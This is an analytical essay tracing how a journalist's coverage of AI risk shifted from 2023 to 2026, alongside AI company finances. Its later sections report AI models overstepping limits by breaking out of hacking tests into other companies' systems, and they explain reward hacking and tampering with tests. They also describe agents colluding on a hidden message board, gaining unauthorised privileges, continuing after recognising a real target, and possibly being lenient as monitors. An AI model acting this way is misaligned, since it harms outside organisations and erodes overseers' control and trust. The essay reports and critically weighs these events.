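### Cheaper competitors

Wong and Warzel's two outcomes leave out a third, in which AI succeeds but many of its investors still lose money because competition drives down the price. Wong had covered a small version of this in *China's DeepSeek Surprise* (January 2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 and that anyone could download. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

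The widely quoted training cost of about $5.6 million was misleading because it covered only the final training run of the model underlying R1 and left out the earlier research and failed experiments. Investors' fear that cheap models would reduce demand for chips was wrong, at least for the next two years. That October, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

The competition has continued. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, a Chinese one, was about three months behind the best closed models. Axios reports that business customers were still paying Anthropic premium prices in July. Whether they keep doing so depends on how much a three-month lead is worth to them, which probably varies a good deal between a bank looking for security flaws and a shop answering customers' emails.

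### The companies' finances in late 2026

The boom has not ended in either of the ways that Wong and Warzel described. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). The revenue is real, but the company was still spending about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but a company with losses that large can't go many months without revenue growth.

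Anthropic priced its shares at $83, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). The shares closed the first day at $97.17, for a value of about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week they had fallen below the offer price, and by 4 December they were about 45% above it, which implies a value near $2.2 trillion. Swings of hundreds of billions of dollars in a fortnight suggest that investors have very little idea what the company is worth. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers sets the price of the whole.

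There is little sign so far of the mass unemployment in the success scenario. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

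The financial half of the warning looks more pressing than it did in 2025. The Bank of England said in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. Both companies then look healthier than they would on revenue from outside customers alone. If the AI company gets into trouble, the chip maker loses an investment and a customer at once. Lenders who cannot see these arrangements may also stop lending to sounder companies.

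## How has his treatment of AI safety changed?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Bill Gates and hundreds of other executives and researchers signed it. Three days later, Wong replied in *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023), previously headlined *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, that the supposed apocalypse "remains science fiction".

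He argued that the warning was a form of advertising. Bender told him that it "makes the product seem more powerful", and Wong added that investors would be foolish to pass up a technology that could end civilisation. He also thought such talk helped the companies shape their own regulation. Altman had asked the Senate for a new agency to oversee AI. Days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI law was too strict. After a backlash, he said the company had no plans to leave.

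Wong also complained that AI was already hurting people through biased facial recognition, sexist recruiting software, financial scams and fake pornography. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, told him that a "sci-fi narrative" distracted from problems that people could start working on at once. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called the extinction story "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention. The article's remedies were mostly ordinary, such as making companies document their training data and enforcing existing civil-rights and consumer law.

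Five of the seven experts he interviewed were critics of the industry, but he also quoted the two who disagreed with them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, said he believed AI could cause a world-ending catastrophe, either by itself or because someone used it to do so, and that "we may have one chance" to avoid it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the executives may have signed out of genuine concern. He also wanted the public to end the arms race between their companies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the statement was an advertisement for them.

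The article's best evidence is Altman's reversal over the European law, which shows how he reacted when a real law threatened his business. The technical forecast is the weakest part. Wong accepted Whittaker's claim that there were no "fundamental step changes" in how the systems worked, but OpenAI announced o1 fifteen months later.

### Did the warnings distract anyone?

Wong supported the distraction claim only with his sources' opinions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce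 their concern about immediate harms. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe throughout.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

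The experiments used only five headlines, far less than years of coverage, and they measured opinion, while Whittaker and Raji were worried about what governments would do. The record from 2023 is mostly against them there too. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose, and Whittaker and Bender gained Twitter followers unusually fast. The best evidence for their concern is the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

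If the warnings had been an effective decoy, money and attention should have moved away from present harms, and there is very little sign that they did. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in AI was growing overall, so present harms might otherwise have received even more attention. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so a shift in funding could take time to appear.

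### Can a profitable warning be true?

The publicity claim is a separate matter. A locksmith profits from warning of burglars, but there may still be burglars. The profit is a reason to give the locksmith's word less weight and look for people who believed the same thing with nothing to sell.

Some people who feared AI had no product to sell. Bengio was a university professor. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, warned in a 2022 talk that a model might kill people once it thought it could, and Newton (2026) points out in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Claude did not exist then. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic.) Altman, as Wong himself reported in 2023, had written about the threat before OpenAI was founded. None of this makes them right, but their belief came before the products, so it can't have originated as marketing.

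Companies also don't always treat frightening facts as good publicity. Willison noted that Google knew by July 2026 that its Gemini models had broken into real companies' systems during testing, but disclosed it only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google explained that the models had stopped and done no harm.

### August 2025

By the time he wrote *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong found the warnings "harder to dismiss", and this time he gave most of the article to the people making them. Soares told him there was no time left to develop adequate safeguards. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that warns about extinction, said AI was two years away from "something we could lose control over".

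Wong also had more evidence to report. In simulated tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, models had deceived and blackmailed users. Assessments suggested they were getting better at helping people build biological weapons. Outside the laboratory, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had called itself "MechaHitler". Wong still thought AI was a long way from being able to wipe out humanity, partly because GPT-5 had failed at simple tasks.

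Wong's most important change in the article was to treat present and future harms as connected. A Meta chatbot had persuaded an elderly man to visit "her" in New York, and he fell on the way and died of his injuries. Wong presented the death as both a failure of existing technology and a warning about what it could become. Raji, whom he had quoted in 2023 on distraction, now told him that today's shortcomings could "blow up into bigger problems tomorrow", though she still rejected talk of self-improving, conscious models. Meanwhile, groups worried about extinction had begun working on privacy and deepfakes.

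The death of a lonely man misled by a chatbot is evidence about how AI companies behave. It is weak evidence about whether a more capable model would escape human control, because the chatbot had not. If competition leads companies to release products with faults they can't reliably correct, there is no obvious reason why they would become more careful as the products become more dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly told Wong that companies unable to prove weak systems safe could not expect stronger ones to be.

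However, Wong took the doomers seriously mainly because a tiny number of people were shaping a very important technology with little public oversight. This is a good argument for regulation but not evidence that the doomers are right. How much the lack of oversight matters depends on how dangerous the technology is, and Wong remained mostly unconvinced of the danger.

### August 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

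In *It May Be Time to Panic About AI*, Wong (2026) traced the crisis to the announcement of o1 in September 2024 and to the way companies train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, the program that gives rewards often can't detect how a model reached its result. Suppose a model passes a hard programming task in 5% of attempts when it works honestly and in 50% when it tampers with the test. Tampering then earns ten times as many rewards per attempt, so training makes it more common. If the task is impossible, only tampering ever earns a reward. This is called reward hacking, and Wong wrote that it gives the models a "mercenary tendency".

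Two weeks after his article appeared, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) largely confirmed this explanation. It named reward hacking as a primary cause and reported that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the AI agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The break-in did not raise their scores. Many agents had found the right answer days earlier and carried on because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade it.

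Wong was too pessimistic about training models to behave safely when he wrote that researchers can't manually instil rules such as "Don't hack other companies". Researchers can't guarantee that a model will follow such a rule, but they can reward it for recognising a broken task and stopping, which OpenAI says it now does more widely. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist cited in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, likewise said that models pursue a goal by any available means unless someone trains them otherwise. He added that competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls if their rivals don't.

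The article goes further with ideas from Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Meinke suggested that training may lead agents to care about a group's success. An agent might then leave notes that help other agents but not its own score, or be lenient when a company uses it to monitor other agents. Wong imagined a coding model quietly sabotaging an attempt to stop its successors from cheating. He described the general idea that a collective of agents could undermine human instructions as speculation, but "far more grounded" than it had been six months earlier.

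OpenAI's report supports the first part. Some agents had abandoned their tasks to collect information and access for what they called a "swarm". OpenAI thinks that training the agents to work in teams led to their unauthorised communication. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests. Wong gave no example of lenient monitoring or sabotaged safety training.

### What the companies' reports confirm

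Wong summed up the OpenAI case by writing that a group of models "colluded for months, undetected by their maker, and hacked another company". The first message dates from 12 May and the break-in from July, so "months" is fair, but "undetected" is too strong. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's researchers told a security conference a week before Wong's article that an outage on 4 July had alerted the company to agents with unauthorised administrative privileges. OpenAI revoked the privileges and carried on. It later disclosed that one of its teams had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was.

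Wong also wrote that none of the agents had warned the staff. OpenAI's account doesn't contradict him, but adds that some agents refused to take part and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

His claim that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had all "broken out" of internal systems needs more correction. It is accurate for OpenAI. But according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude used an internet connection that a configuration mistake had left open, after Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta's model also got online through a mistake, made by the testing company Irregular, which was Anthropic's partner in the affected tests too. Because two of the four companies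 had trouble with the same contractor, the list is weaker evidence of a general tendency to escape than it looks.

Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the harness being the software around a model. That description is too lenient on its models, because Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued each time. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that one of its planned actions would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

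Like the companies, a government body saw this kind of behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute found AI agents taking unsanctioned actions towards real people and organisations during hacking tests, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### Was panic warranted?

Wong quoted nobody who disagreed, although such experts were easy to find. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) had interviewed John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, who pointed out that the abilities that let models attack computer systems also help people defend them. He added that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares, had always talked about how dangerous its models were, and that investors took this to mean that the models were powerful.

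Thickstun may be right about defence in the long run. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Wong that in the near term defenders would be unable to fix flaws as quickly as models found them. Michael Dalton of OpenAI said in August that fully automated attacks were real and that nobody had demonstrated an equivalent defence.

In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the word "rogue" a convenient framing that excuses the company's poor engineering while making its models look extremely powerful. Wong made a similar objection in 2023. Khlaaf works at the institute, which Whittaker co-founded.

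OpenAI's own findings support Khlaaf on the engineering. The company was not running its usual monitoring on these tests, and its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But careless engineering and dangerous models can both be to blame, because a flaw in a test environment matters much more when the model inside will search for it, and other companies will be careless too. The incidents justified alarm about how the companies tested their models, but they were weaker evidence that nobody could control such models, since OpenAI had not used the controls it already had.

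### Wong and the wider shift

None of the four experts Wong quoted from interviews in August 2026 was a sceptic. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, and Jason Hausenloy works at the Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction risk Wong had dismissed in 2023 as "a tweet, not scripture". Wong called his sources independent, but one of them, Meinke, works for an organisation that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as the article acknowledges. Quoting a computer scientist like Thickstun would have improved the article.

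Wong went from dismissing the danger to writing that it was "past time to start worrying", but the headlines exaggerate the change. The dangers he described in 2026 were theft, falsified drug trials, disinformation and hacking on a scale defenders could not handle. He did not predict human extinction then or in either of the earlier articles.

He remained distrustful of the companies in the Anthropic profile and the Mythos article, and in August 2026 he observed that the incidents advertised the power of OpenAI's products shortly before it was due to sell shares. But while in 2023 he had treated the companies' motives as a reason to doubt their warnings, by 2026 he treated their recklessness as a reason to fear what they were building, and he saw the lack of outside control, which had always bothered him, as part of the danger.

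Many other journalists' coverage changed in a similar way at about the same time. WNYC ran a 41-minute segment with Wong on 17 August, and the next day *The New York Times* published an interview headlined "The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control". CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026) lists that interview among several articles on the incidents. In early September, Wong's colleague Josh Tyrangiel said on PBS that "we should be very worried".

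A few days later Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Newton reports that Coxon's post had 159 million views, and that Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) described dozens of politicians calling for new rules.

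Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, and thought the difference this time was the post's reach and the political climate. The hacking incidents probably did much to create that climate. Wong wrote about a month before the peak, but he was responding to the same events as everyone else, so there is little reason to credit him with starting the shift.

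In the British magazine *Prospect*, Ball's essay *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* still called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed, much as Wong had in 2023. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* was closer to Wong's 2026 view. It treated extinction as uncertain and other catastrophes as a clear risk, and asked why ruthless private companies should have so much power over the future.
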